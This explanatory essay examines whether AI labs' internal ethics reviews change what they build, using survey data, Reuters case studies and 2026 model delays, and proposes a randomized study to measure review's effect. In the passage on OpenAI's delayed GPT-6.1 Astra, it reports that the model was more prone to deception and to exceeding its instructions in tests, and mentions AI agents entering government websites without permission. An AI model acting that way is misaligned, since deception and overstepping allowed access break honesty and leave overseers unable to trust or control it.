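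The 17% could be too high an estimate of the effect, because some authors would have made the changes anyway and the study has no comparison with similar papers that nobody flagged. It could also be too low, since it leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of the criticism. A lab's committee should have more effect than conference reviewers, because it can step in before the work is finished and may still have some power when the team wants to launch. But its influence can fade after the meeting if nobody checks that the team met its conditions.

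Review can also change what people report without changing what they do. In 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked authors to disclose how much they paid crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks such as labelling images. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) reports that 54% of papers using crowdworkers disclosed payments that year, up from 12% the year before. The checklist also asked about review by an ethics board, but the share of papers mentioning such review rose only from 18% to 19%. The samples were small, with 34 papers in 2020 and 48 in 2021. More openness about pay is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone paid the workers more.

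### Products that companies stopped or changed

No comparable measurements exist for AI labs, so the evidence there consists of individual cases. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) describes several, based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

| Company | Proposal | Who considered it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers at Google Cloud | Unanimous refusal in October 2020 |
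| Google | New services that read people's emotions | More than a dozen top executives and engineers | Held back from 2020 |
| Microsoft | Software that copies a voice from a short sample | Specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, who consulted the company's president | Release in February 2021, with restrictions |
| IBM | Face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings early in the pandemic | About 20 department heads | Refusal |

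Google's refusal of the lending project is the most convincing of these examples. A client had asked for the system, and Google Cloud expected the market to become worth billions of dollars a year, so the project would probably have gone ahead if the committee had not rejected it. The committee feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination. It also told the sales team to turn down all similar deals until research on bias had improved. Google still hoped to develop such products eventually, so the decision amounted to a long delay.

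A Microsoft review committee restricted the company's voice-copying software. The committee debated for more than two years because the software could help people who had lost their speech but could also produce fake recordings of politicians. Microsoft then had to verify that the person whose voice it copied had consented, and specially trained staff had to approve each purchase.

The IBM case is weaker evidence. IBM announced six months later that it was giving up its face recognition service, so the client might not have kept the system for long even if the board had approved it.

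All four accounts come from people whose job was to run or represent these processes, so they had little reason to tell Reuters about any time an executive ignored them.

In 2026, two labs publicly held back major models. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) describes the decision as a refusal to release the model rather than a delay. In tests, the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

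OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, so the company clearly changed course at a late stage. It is less clear how much review contributed to that decision. Jain's explanation was about the model's behaviour, and the role of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is uncertain. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. It had recently disclosed that AI agents had entered government websites without permission, and it announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

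Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks that November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This delay too could have been prompted by reviewers, security staff or Amodei.

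Companies have also approved work in which critics later identified harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives two examples of unethical corporate research that passed review: a Microsoft chatbot that could spread disinformation, and a Google research paper that contributed to the surveillance of Uighurs in China. Neither example shows whether the reviewers missed the danger or somebody overruled them. A company whose reviewers missed the danger needs better reviewers or more outside advice, but better reviewers would make no difference if somebody overruled them.

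### Is review mainly for show?

Critics say that companies review their AI projects mainly to protect their reputations, and some of the best evidence for this comes from practitioners. In several studies that Deng and colleagues read, practitioners feared that a lack of time and money was turning their work into box-ticking, and a few researchers found that companies followed ethical practices only when these suited the business.

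When American law banned discrimination at work, many employers set up personnel procedures to show that they were complying. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of good faith, even where employers treated their staff no differently than before. Legal scholars call this "symbolic compliance". A lab could likewise point to its review committee after a scandal, even if the committee had never changed what the lab built or released.

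The Stanford survey also gives the critics some support. Of the respondents, 73% thought the process had made public criticism of their project less likely, but only 58% thought it had influenced the design. Some researchers apparently felt that the panel had protected them from criticism without changing their plans.

One reply is that a selfish motive can still produce a good result. If Google refused the lending project purely to avoid bad headlines, the people the project might have discriminated against were just as well off as if Google had refused out of concern for them. The motive matters more when a harm is unlikely to make headlines. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly worse careers advice to people who write in a regional dialect. Few users would notice, so a company that cared only about its reputation would have little reason to fix it.

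Defenders also argue that good review leads to few refusals because reviewers persuade teams early. Stanford's panel refused none of its 41 proposals but obtained several specific promises. One engineer there described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology, because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. This is a fair point, but a committee with no power would also refuse nothing. To tell whether a panel had persuaded a team or simply lacked power, outsiders would need to see the team's plans from before and after the review.

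Companies can also reply that confidentiality hides their successes as well as their failures. But they choose which cases to reveal, and they are more likely to disclose a principled refusal than a warning they ignored. The lack of public cases is therefore poor evidence for either side, and only the companies can do much to change that.

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra and deserves credit for it, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. That is an argument for outside regulation, and it applies even if a lab's internal review is effective.

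### How to measure the effect

A large lab could find out fairly easily how much its reviews change its projects. Before first speaking to a reviewer, a project team would write down what it planned to build, who would have access, when it would launch and what safeguards it would include. An outside research group would keep this plan sealed.

The lab would then randomly assign projects of ordinary risk to either a full early review or a brief check shortly before launch. Dangerous projects would all get the full review and be left out of the comparison, because giving them only a brief check would be irresponsible.

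After each launch or cancellation, assessors who did not know which review a project had received would compare the result with the sealed plan. They could use the categories from the ICLR study and add delays and cancellations. They should also judge whether each change was an improvement, because otherwise a review could score well by causing changes that didn't help.

If 10% of projects changed substantially after a brief check and 25% after a full review, a lab comparing the two would need about 100 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Microsoft received 300 sensitive cases in 2023, so a company of that size might have enough projects within about a year.

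Measuring harm would be much harder. If 1% of releases led to serious harm after a brief check and a full review halved that, the same calculation shows that a lab would need more than 9,000 projects to detect the difference. No lab releases that many products of the same kind, so labs would have to learn about harm from individual cases. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that approval before a study starts has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that ethics committees should also review research afterwards. A lab could do the same with its own releases.

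Teams might try to game the study by filling their plans with features they were happy to give up. Keeping the plans from reviewers and managers would remove most of the incentive. Engineers would also carry lessons from full reviews into projects in the other group, which would make full review look less useful than it is. The lab could reduce this by assigning whole teams instead of single projects, but it would then need more projects.

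The study would still miss ideas that teams never proposed because they expected an objection. If a lab introduced review one division at a time, researchers could check whether people proposed different kinds of projects once the reviewers arrived. The lab should also agree in advance that the outside group will publish the results whatever they are, because otherwise the public would mostly hear from labs whose reviews had worked.
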